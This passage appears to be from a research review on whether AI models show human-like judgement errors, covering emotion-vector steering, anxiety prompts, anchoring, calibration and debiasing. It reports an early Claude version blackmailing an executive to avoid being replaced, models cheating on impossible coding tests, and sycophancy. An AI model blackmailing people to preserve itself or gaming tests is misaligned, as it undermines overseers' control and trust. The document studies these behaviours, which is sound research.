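The best protection is to make predictions before seeing the results. McCoy and colleagues used the training process to predict which tasks would be hard for GPT-4, including some that no one would choose as a test for people. Resource-rational explanations, which treat errors as a result of saving effort, should also be easier to test on AI models than on people, because researchers can measure how much reasoning a model writes out and often limit it. If an error stayed the same size however little effort extra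 reasoning took, it would be hard to explain as a way of saving effort.

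## Do AI models have something that works like emotion, and does it change their judgement?

AI models' errors can be explained without emotion, but that doesn't show the models have none. In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues reported finding patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity that correspond to emotions such as fear and desperation. Strengthening or weakening these patterns changed the model's choices.

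Other researchers have put emotional text before a question to see whether the answer changes. The text often changes a model's tone, but its effects on judgement are smaller and less consistent.

### Finding a pattern for each emotion

Each layer of a language model turns every piece of text it processes into a long list of numbers. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for the pattern in these numbers that goes with each of 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "brooding".

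1. The model wrote one-paragraph stories in which a character felt the emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. That makes 1,200 stories per emotion and about 205,000 in total.
2. The researchers fed the stories back into the model and averaged its internal activity over each one, starting at the 50th piece of text, when the emotion should be clear.
3. They averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions, which left what was distinctive about the fear stories, for example.
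4. They removed the main patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral text.

The result for each emotion is a list of numbers called an *emotion vector*. Comparing it with the model's activity shows how strongly the pattern is present at any point in a text. To steer the model, the researchers add some of the vector to the activity:

new activity = original activity + strength × emotion vector

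The patterns also respond to messages that don't mention an emotion. In one test, a user said they had taken some Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for advice. As the stated dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" pattern became stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker. A related pattern, "terrified", was stronger at 8,000 mg than at 1,000 mg even when the user said they felt great and wanted more, so this pattern wasn't just reflecting the user's mood.

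The dose test helps answer Barenholtz, who found that simple word statistics can also identify the emotion in a story. Much of that ability comes from the statistics for the emotion words themselves. But two messages that differ by one digit have nearly the same word statistics, so a method that only averages them should give nearly the same result for both, even if one describes an overdose.

### Making an option more attractive

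To test whether the patterns affect choices, Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities and asked the model which it would prefer in every possible pair. They converted the answers into Elo ratings, which are used in chess to rank players by their results against each other. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

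They then steered the model while it read half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised an activity's rating by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the standard Elo scale, the probability of choosing an option rated d points above the alternative is

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

The model would choose at random between two activities with equal ratings. If steering raised one activity's rating by 212 points, the model would choose that activity 77% of the time. If steering lowered its rating by 303 points, the model would choose it 15% of the time.

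This is a large change, but the added pattern was also large, at half the average size of the model's activity at that layer. Steering may also have changed how the model interpreted the options, so that it saw something hostile in an ordinary task like formatting a spreadsheet. Either way, the model's preference changed although the task was the same, much as a person in a bad mood might turn down an invitation they would normally accept.

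### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

In another experiment, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from emails that another AI system was about to replace it, and that the executive responsible was having an affair. The model used blackmail in 22% of tests like this one. According to *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), steering it toward "desperate" raised the rate to 72%, and steering it toward "calm" reduced the rate to zero. Anthropic never released this version, and the released version rarely uses blackmail.

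Sofroniew and colleagues also found that steering the model moderately toward "angry" increased blackmail, but steering it strongly made it tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Weakening "nervous" also increased blackmail, as if the model had lost its hesitation. If steering had simply damaged the model, the effects would probably not have matched the individual emotions so well.

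The researchers also gave the model programming tasks that it couldn't complete without cheating, such as adding up a list of numbers within an impossible time limit. The "desperate" pattern grew stronger with each failed attempt and peaked when the model considered a trick that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Steering toward "desperate" raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%, while steering toward "calm" reduced it.

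When the researchers weakened "calm", the model cheated with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." When they strengthened "desperate", it cheated just as much, but its written reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical, with no sign of desperation.

Strengthening positive emotion patterns such as "happy", "loving" and "calm" made the model more sycophantic, and suppressing them made it less sycophantic but harsher. Making a model calmer therefore reduces cheating but increases sycophancy, so developers can't use it to fix both problems.

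Similar methods work on other models. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) steered three open models along two scales, unpleasant to pleasant and calm to excited, and could make them more or less sycophantic and more or less likely to refuse requests. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* reports changes in behaviour at every size tested, from 124 million to 3 billion adjustable weights. But steering also had odd side effects, such as Chinese text from a Qwen model and emoji from a Gemma model, so it can change more than the intended emotion.

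### Emotions or concepts of emotions?

Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that Claude feels anything, and they found no lasting emotional state in its internal activity. The patterns mostly reflect the emotion that matters for the current passage. If Claude writes a story about a frightened character, the patterns reflect the character's fear, and afterwards they may go back to reflecting Claude's side of the conversation. Claude can look back at earlier text, so it could keep track of an emotion without a lasting internal state.

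Goldenberg and Gross think an emotion has to reorganise attention, speed and motivation. They object that Claude's patterns only change which words are likely to come next, as any other feature of the context would, and point out that the network carries out the same fixed sequence of calculations whatever the emotion.

That last point seems too strong, because what the model attends to can change even when the sequence is fixed. At each step, the network calculates how much weight to give each earlier piece of text, and this calculation uses the same internal activity that steering changes. A "desperate" pattern could therefore narrow what the model takes into account. The published experiments don't show whether this happens because, as Goldenberg and Gross point out, they mostly measured what the model wrote and chose.

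Their other main argument is that brain imaging hasn't found a consistent pattern of activity for each human emotion, so a single, stable pattern for fear in a model looks more like a learned concept than an emotion. But they also accept that an emotion needn't take any particular physical form, so it isn't clear why fear in a machine would have to vary as it does in a brain.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* accepts the steering results as strong evidence that the patterns affect behaviour, but not as evidence that they coordinate attention, memory and readiness to act. It also notes that nobody has systematically tested whether the patterns stay the same when a text is reworded without changing its meaning.

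### A frightened gambler

Blackmail and cheating are misconduct, so they are weak evidence about the errors psychologists study. Loss aversion is a better test, because in people it seems to depend on emotion. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested for it mainly in Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. Normally, the model chose whichever option was worth more on average and showed little loss aversion. The researchers then introduced fear, either by telling the model to feel afraid or by steering its internal activity.

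| | Told to feel afraid | Steered toward fear |
|---|---|---|
| Sure sum or a gamble | Almost never gambled | Gambled less, but still responded to the payoff |
| Bets that could lose money | Refused them all | Wanted extra compensation to risk any loss |
| Written reasoning | Neutral, about how fear should affect the choice | Sounded frightened |

For a bet with equal chances of winning and losing, the smallest gain that a person would accept can be written as

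required gain = a + λ × possible loss

Someone who cares only about the average result has a = 0 and λ = 1, so they need a possible gain of at least $50 to risk losing $50. Loss aversion normally means a higher λ, but the steered model had a higher a, which is a fixed extra gain required for taking any risk. If a were $20 and λ were 1, for example, the model would risk losing $50 only for a possible gain of at least $70.

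The model that was told to feel afraid seems to have imitated a frightened person and exaggerated, while the steered model behaved more like someone who was actually frightened. This fits the evidence from patients with amygdala damage, since a system with little fear showed little loss aversion and became more cautious about losses when something like fear was added. But most of the AI evidence comes from one small model, and steering had weaker and less reliable effects than instructions did.

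Steering also didn't always produce the human pattern. Anger makes people rely more on stereotypes, but steering Qwen3-4B toward anger or sadness didn't reliably have this effect. Angry people also tend to give less to welfare recipients, but the model gave more when steered toward anger.

### Anxious text and anxious answers

Users can describe distressing events to a model, even though most can't alter its internal activity. In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a standard anxiety questionnaire, with statements such as "I am tense" and scores from 20 to 80. GPT-4 scored 30.8 on average, which would count as low anxiety in a person. After first-person accounts of traumatic events, such as a car accident or an ambush, it scored 67.8. When a relaxation exercise followed the account, it scored 44.4.

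The researchers use "anxiety" as a metaphor for these answers. A model that has just read a first-person account of an ambush may agree with the statement "I am tense" only because that is how the account would continue. The questionnaire can't show whether the model would judge anything differently.

An earlier study, *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues, 2023), did test for this by putting anxious texts before questions designed to detect prejudice. In one question, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book an Uber, and the model is asked which of them was not comfortable using the phone. The question doesn't contain the answer, so naming either one is a mistake.

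Texts that produced higher anxiety scores also led to more of these mistakes. Apart from this link, though, anxious and neutral texts increased the mistakes by about the same amount compared with no text. Much of the effect may therefore come from putting any text before the question. Two of the six models, GPT-4 and Claude-1, showed no positive link between anxiety and bias, but GPT-4's training data included the test questions.

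A newer paper, *Inducing State Anxiety in LLM Agents Reproduces Human-Like Biases in Consumer Decision-Making*, reports that ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought less healthy groceries after reading traumatic stories, consistently across 2,250 runs and three budgets. This is good evidence of an effect on choices, but it is evidence about anxiety only if a neutral story of the same length doesn't have the same effect. A model might also reasonably choose comfort food for someone who has just been through something awful.

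### Kinder words or worse advice?

Emotional messages clearly change how models talk. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* tested answers to patients with a brain aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that could burst. Gemini 3 Pro opened with empathy in 85% of its answers to patients who feared a rupture and 40% of its answers to patients who feared the treatment. It opened with its recommendation in 4.5% of answers to the first group and 30% of answers to the second. These figures measure the tone of the answers, not the advice itself.

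*The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a user's distress makes models more likely to support a rash decision. In one scenario, an office worker with about 500 followers, $75 a month in writing income and six months of savings wants to quit and write full-time. The user gave the same facts over several messages, with or without signs of distress, then asked for approval and pushed back against any doubts. An AI judge rated each model's support for the plan from 0 to 100.

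| Model | No emotion | Distress |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3 | 68.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 47.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2 | 27.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.0 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.1 | 17.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.1 | 6.9 |

Support rose from 18.6 to 31.5 on average, and only Claude Opus 4.8 showed no significant change. Scores from a second AI judge showed almost the same increase. Spreading the facts over several messages made much less difference than adding distress, so the length of the conversation probably isn't the main cause.

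However, the score mixes tone with advice. It adds up eight items, each rated from 0 to 4. Four measure encouragement, optimism, praise and a supportive tone, and the other four measure how much the model warned the user. If the first four ratings each rose by one point and the warning ratings stayed the same, the total would rise by 12.5 points out of 100, almost exactly the increase that Shin and colleagues found. The average therefore can't show whether the models gave worse advice or the same advice more gently.

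The distressed user also gave the models new information. Someone who is burnt out and says "I can only breathe when I write" has a better reason to leave their job than someone who merely likes writing. A good adviser might take that into account and still warn them about the money.

Tone is easier to separate from judgement when a question has a correct answer. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a short emotional sentence before questions in mathematics, medicine and other subjects. On school maths problems, four models got between 93.9% and 95.0% right without the sentence. None of the six emotions, which included fear, anger and sadness, changed a model's score by more than 2 percentage points. Rewriting the questions lowered some scores by over 7 points. Emotional sentences had larger effects on questions about social situations, but no emotion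 consistently raised or lowered scores.

*Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models on the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players have to learn which decks of cards lose money. The researchers prompted the models to imagine an emotional scene before playing. On average, emotion had no significant effect on how well the models played.

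Some models explored the decks differently in the anger condition. With the simplest playing method, Qwen2.5-7B settled on one deck about 11 rounds earlier, which resembles the narrowing that Goldenberg and Gross look for, but gpt-oss-20b settled later. Ho and colleagues compared many combinations of model and playing method, so a few differences could be due to chance.

A single sentence of emotional text therefore has little effect on how models answer most questions with a correct answer. Emotional text has more effect on advice and shopping, where the user's feelings can be a good reason to answer differently.

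### What follows if nothing is felt

Even if AI models feel nothing and have only learned concepts of emotions, the "desperate" pattern made Claude more likely to cheat. A lack of feeling therefore doesn't guarantee unbiased decisions.

But steering shows only that a pattern can change a decision. To test whether it causes the errors that models normally make, researchers would have to weaken it in ordinary use and see whether the errors became less common. The blackmail experiment came closest, because steering toward "calm" eliminated behaviour that the model had shown in 22% of unsteered tests. Sofroniew and colleagues didn't try this with anchoring or the conjunction fallacy. Simple procedures can produce both errors, so there is no strong reason to expect that steering toward "calm" would prevent them.

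These experiments can't settle whether a model feels anything. A pattern that makes a model more cautious would produce the same behaviour whether or not the model feels fear. Asking the model doesn't help much either, because it learned to describe feelings from people who have them. The lack of a lasting emotional state doesn't prove that a model feels nothing, since a feeling could be brief.

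## Do greater capability, longer reasoning or instructions remove the errors?

Greater capability removes some errors. For example, the leading models of late 2026 commit the conjunction fallacy far less often than GPT-3.5 did. Longer reasoning helps when a model has something to work out, but it can't supply missing knowledge, and it makes some tasks harder. Telling a model to avoid a bias is the least reliable remedy and can make the bias worse.

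### More capable models

In the large test by Knipper and colleagues, bigger models generally gave fewer biased answers. One reason may be that their quick answers improved. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) used trick questions with an obvious but wrong answer. Writing out the steps helped models avoid that answer, but the ChatGPT models answered most questions correctly even when they had to reply as briefly as possible.

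A model that makes fewer errors may also make errors of a different kind. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split models' errors into bias and variance, as in the example of the two judges. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, and they wanted to know whether advanced AI is more likely to fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They usually put each question to a model at least 30 times and calculated

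incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Judge A, who was always two years too harsh, would score 0. Judge B, whose errors averaged out, would score 1.

Larger models in the Qwen3 family made fewer errors on general-knowledge questions at every difficulty level. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more systematic than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be more random, although this trend was noisy.

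A model's errors can be more random even when it makes less error overall. Suppose a small model's error on hard questions is 9 from squared bias and 4 from variance, while a larger model's is 1 and 2. The larger model has less of both, but its incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, is 67% instead of 31% because squared bias fell by a larger proportion than variance.

The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. Averaging n independent answers divides the variance by n and leaves the bias alone:

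error = bias² + variance/n

Averaging four answers halves the larger model's error, from 3 to 1.5, but reduces the small model's only from 13 to 10. When Hägele and colleagues averaged answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, the variance fell as the formula predicts and the bias didn't change.

Their tests covered science, general knowledge, coding and AI safety, so they don't show that anchoring or framing errors are becoming random. Some anchoring errors are almost perfectly consistent. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, swapping a low expert forecast for a high one moved GPT-4's average answer on two questions by exactly the difference between the forecasts, so averaging more answers wouldn't have reduced the error.

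### Longer reasoning and anchors

Two of the main studies of anchoring found less of it in reasoning models. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* used two kinds of question. In one, the model first compared a quantity with a given number, for example by saying whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then estimated the quantity. In the other, an irrelevant sentence such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" came before a question such as how much a pelican weighs. For five of the eleven models, the table shows the percentage of questions on which the model was clearly affected.

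| Model | Higher or lower? | Irrelevant number |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 50.0 | 61.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.3 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 31.7 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3 235B (reasoning) | 33.3 | 5.0 |

The gap between the smallest model and GPT-4o is much larger than the gap between GPT-4o and the reasoning models. Across both kinds of question, the reasoning models were affected on 22% and 25% of questions, compared with 27% for GPT-4o. With only 100 questions, this small difference is weak evidence that reasoning reduced the errors. The test with irrelevant numbers counted any large, consistent change in the answer as an effect, including a change away from the number.

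Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had models negotiate the prices of 161 items from online classified adverts, and in some negotiations told the seller to open with a price above its target. They scored the buyer's result on a scale where 1 means paying its target price and 0 means paying the most it could reasonably accept. The table shows how much the high opening price lowered the buyer's score.

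| Buyer | Buyer not warned | Buyer told about the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ (reasoning) | 0.26 | 0.00 |

For an apartment with a seller hoping for $2,550 and a buyer hoping for $1,530, a loss of 0.40 is nearly $290. QwQ lost less than Qwen2.5, and because QwQ was built from Qwen2.5, this is a better comparison than one between unrelated models. But o1 did no better than GPT-4o until it got the warning. Paying more after a high opening offer isn't purely an anchoring error, since the offer is some evidence that the seller will hold out for more.

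The least encouraging results come from *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, where neither step-by-step reasoning nor an instruction to ignore another player's forecast clearly helped GPT-4 or GPT-4o across 12 questions from a prediction game. In one question, the model had to predict next Sunday's temperature in Ottawa after seeing last Sunday's temperature, 68°F, and another player's forecast of either 60°F or 76°F. GPT-4o's average answers to the two versions were 15.3 degrees apart, so it almost copied the forecast. The gap was 15.9 degrees when it reasoned step by step and 15.6 when the prompt told it to ignore the forecast, though the prompt for one of these remedies also called the other player an expert. Over the whole question set, GPT-4 was still less anchored than people, with an average anchoring index of 0.45 compared with 0.61.

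Differences between the tasks could explain much of the disagreement. A number from a slot machine is irrelevant to a question about pelicans, but another player's forecast may contain real information about the weather. The newer models that Jhang tested also followed numbers from a reliable source while ignoring random ones. Reasoning also needs relevant information to work with. A buyer can keep checking the price against its own target, but a forecaster can't determine next Sunday's temperature by thinking longer.

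The models also differed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o can write out steps when asked, but they lack the further training that makes a reasoning model. Given the task, it may have been sensible for GPT-4o to use the forecast at first, but not after it was told to ignore the forecast.

### Longer reasoning and confidence

Studies of confidence also seem to contradict each other. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) asked models how confident experts are in statements about climate and health. Reasoning models got 48.7% right, and larger reasoning budgets made them more overconfident. By contrast, *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated than similar models without reasoning training, and that this advantage grew with model size. Reasoning models were also better calibrated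 on LifeEval.

These results are compatible because training a model to reason is different from making it reason for longer. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* also tested longer reasoning and found that it didn't reliably improve calibration further.

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of model size and reasoning effort in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*. They asked eleven models to estimate 400 statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious, and to give a range for each that should contain the true value 95% of the time. Depending on the model, the ranges contained the true value only 9 to 44% of the time. The figure was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

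More reasoning effort made the models' ranges somewhat wider, but the ranges didn't contain the true value significantly more often. Some models did become more accurate. GPT-5.2's typical error fell from 71% of the true value at low effort to 39% at medium, then barely changed at high. Claude Opus's typical error stayed at about 23% throughout. Some of the other comparisons are misleading because, at low effort, DeepSeek's reasoning model used up its allowance and gave no valid answer to 89% of the questions.

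Longer reasoning can reduce a model's overconfidence without making it less confident. In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026), average confidence exceeded accuracy by 49 points with no reasoning and by about 25 with heavy reasoning. The gap narrowed because the model got more answers right, but with heavy reasoning it was still about 98% confident while being right 74% of the time.

A statistical correction worked better than extra thought. Hobor and colleagues used *conformal prediction*, which needs a set of similar questions with known answers:

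1. For each of these questions, divide the distance between the estimate and the truth by the width of the model's range.
2. Find the value that covers about 95% of the results.
3. Multiply the width of each new range by that value, and extend the new range that far on each side of the estimate.

Suppose the value is 1.8 and a model estimates 30%, with a range of 25 to 35%. That range is 10 points wide, so the corrected range is 30 ± 18 (10 × 1.8), or 12 to 48%. After this correction, the ranges contained the truth close to 95% of the time in most cases. The method doesn't improve the estimates, and a wider range around a bad estimate reflects the uncertainty but isn't very useful. On American health statistics, the models' median estimate was 18% when the true median was 40.3%.

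Search had opposite effects in the two studies. Accuracy rose to 89.3% with search in the experiment by Lacombe and colleagues. In a small trial by Hobor and colleagues, search made estimates worse overall and more than doubled Claude Sonnet's typical error. Hobor and colleagues had calculated their statistics from raw data, choosing ones that no published source states directly, so a search could find related figures but not the answer. Lacombe and colleagues asked about experts' confidence in climate statements, which may be in print.

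### When reasoning makes answers worse

People who describe a face in words are sometimes worse at recognising it afterwards. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, chose six tasks on which thinking in words makes people do worse, and predicted that it would also harm AI models on three of them:

- **Made-up grammar.** The model sees 15 strings of letters that follow a hidden set of rules and decides whether a new string follows them too.
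- **Faces.** The model sees a face and picks the same person from five other pictures.
- **Rules with exceptions.** The model learns which of two groups each of ten vehicles belongs to, going through the list again and again until it gets them all right.

| Task | GPT-4o, direct answer | GPT-4o, step by step | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct answer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
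| Grammar, % right | 87.5 | 64.4 | 65.9 | 67.7 |
| Faces, % right | 64.0 | 51.2 | 97.8 | 94.8 |
| Vehicles, rounds needed | 2.9 | 12.5 | 2.3 | 6.4 |

The reasoning model o1-preview got 57.7% of a sample of the grammar problems right, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o got 94% of the same problems right without reasoning.

The vehicle task shows most clearly how reasoning can hurt performance. One feature predicted a vehicle's group 80% of the time, but each vehicle also had its own colour, so a model could instead remember which colour went with which group. When GPT-4o reasoned, it stayed at about eight vehicles out of ten correct, the score the 80% rule would give, even though the right answers were already in the conversation. People who try to explain the groups also tend towards the general rule and learn more slowly.

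On the other three tasks, step-by-step reasoning didn't consistently harm models' performance as deliberation harms people's. People who explain how two contradictory statements could both be true become worse at noticing the contradiction. On one set of such statements, step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53% to 94% but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 73% to 68%. People also choose worse apartments after deliberating over more details than they can remember. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose better ones when it reasoned step by step, probably because it could reread the details. In the version they published in 2025, Liu and colleagues call the effects on these three tasks mixed.

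Studies of later models have used different tasks, so they don't show whether today's leading models would still do badly on the made-up grammars. They do show that the general problem persisted in models released after 2024. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested tasks that depend on individual letters, such as recognising palindromes. Turning on reasoning made Qwen3.6-27B worse at some of these tasks and made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended thinking improved answers to questions about what people mean in social situations, but worsened answers to some trick questions and questions about everyday physics, where the first answer was sometimes right.

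Long reasoning often accompanies wrong answers but may not cause them, because hard questions lead to both. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared a model's longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Accuracy was similar, but errors in the longer attempts were more random. Yet when they gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and most models' errors became slightly less random. An unusually long attempt may therefore be a sign that the model is having trouble with the question, rather than the cause of the trouble. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) provides stronger evidence that long reasoning does harm on questions about other people's beliefs, because limiting its length reduced the problem.

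### Telling a model to avoid the error

Instructions are the easiest remedy to try, but earlier experiments with them were discouraging. Telling models to answer as a rational investor barely changed their choices, and telling models not to be sycophantic made one of them more sycophantic.

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* tried several instructions on two small models. When asked to think carefully, Llama 3.1 8B was anchored on 36.8% of questions, up from 34.7%, and Qwen2.5 7B on 43%, up from 40%. Giving Llama relevant background knowledge raised its rate to 50.5%. Asking the models to set a standard for a good answer before giving one worked best, reducing Llama's rate to 24.7%, but it didn't help Qwen.

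Huang and colleagues found in *CogBias* that the effect of an instruction depends on the bias. Debiasing instructions made models much less likely to favour an option because of its position, but the same approach lowered accuracy by 4.4 points on judgement biases such as anchoring and sunk costs. A model can ignore the order of the options without knowing the answer, but to correct for an anchor it has to know what it would have answered without the anchor, and a warning doesn't provide that information.

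### Changing a model's internal activity

Since instructions worked poorly on judgement biases, Huang and colleagues also tried to remove them by steering. They used pairs of almost identical prompts. For example, one prompt might state that similar past cases often predict what will happen, and the other that they don't. They recorded the model's internal activity at the end of each prompt and subtracted the average for the second kind from the average for the first. They then subtracted the resulting vector from the model's activity while it answered questions, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues added their emotion vectors.

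Researchers tried 31 steering strengths at three layers for each type of bias, and the best settings reduced biased responses by 26 to 32%. On a scale where an unsteered model scores 0.5, a typical reduction lowers the score to about 0.36.

Steering reduced general ability by widely varying amounts. On 25 tests, Llama 3.3 70B lost less than 1 point on average. Qwen2.5 72B lost 19 points when the researchers steered it against judgement biases, and about 1 point or less when they targeted social stereotypes or option order. For almost any use, reducing anchoring by about a quarter would not justify losing 19 points of general ability.

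It's also doubtful that the directions represent the biases. Random directions reduced bias too, and the learned ones did only 1.6% better. A direction found for one type of bias worked almost as well on the others. This suggests that much of the benefit came from disturbing the model so that it responded less to the prompt, which might also explain Qwen's loss of ability. Choosing the best of 93 settings probably also made the reductions look somewhat larger than they were.

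The directions may partly represent advice rather than bias, because the paired prompts differ in the advice they give. This problem was more obvious in an earlier version of the experiment, where only one prompt in each pair contained a debiasing instruction. A simple classifier could tell the two kinds of prompt apart more than 99% of the time, mostly by detecting that instruction.

### Remedies that work on people

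Warnings do little to stop people from anchoring. Takenami and colleagues cite a 2021 study of property appraisals in which knowing about the effect didn't weaken it. In their own experiment, warnings did reduce anchoring in the models acting as buyers, especially QwQ, but GPT-4o's failure to ignore a forecast looks much more like the human result. A warning seems most likely to help when a model already has its own figure to use.

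The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage showed in 1995 that people solve base-rate problems better with *natural frequencies*, meaning counts instead of percentages. The leading AI models already do equally well with both formats, so switching to counts would help them little. It might still help smaller models that pick the wrong percentage out of a story.

Training helps people avoid some errors, such as the gambler's fallacy. The closest equivalent for a model is further training on good answers. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* tested this by training two small models on conversations without anchoring. The share of new questions with anchoring fell only from 34.7% to 33.3% for Llama and from 40% to 37% for Qwen. This is a weak test because the amount of extra training was small, and developers' much larger training runs have evidently done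 more to reduce errors about probability.

Psychologists also advise people to look at a question from several angles, and this has worked fairly well for AI models. Models became much less sycophantic when they wrote down the answer they would give if the user had suggested the opposite. A similar method reduced anchoring in GPT-4. When it was given both the low and the high forecast, its answers to 8 of the 12 questions returned almost exactly to what they had been without any forecast. On the Ottawa question, it answered 68.5°F, close to last Sunday's temperature.

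On the other four questions, both forecasts were on the same side of GPT-4's original answer, and its new answers stayed far from the original. A second opinion corrects an anchor only if it errs in the opposite direction, and someone who doesn't know the answer usually can't tell whether it does. Asking the same model for several estimates has a similar weakness, which may be one reason it didn't reliably make the models Jhang tested more accurate.
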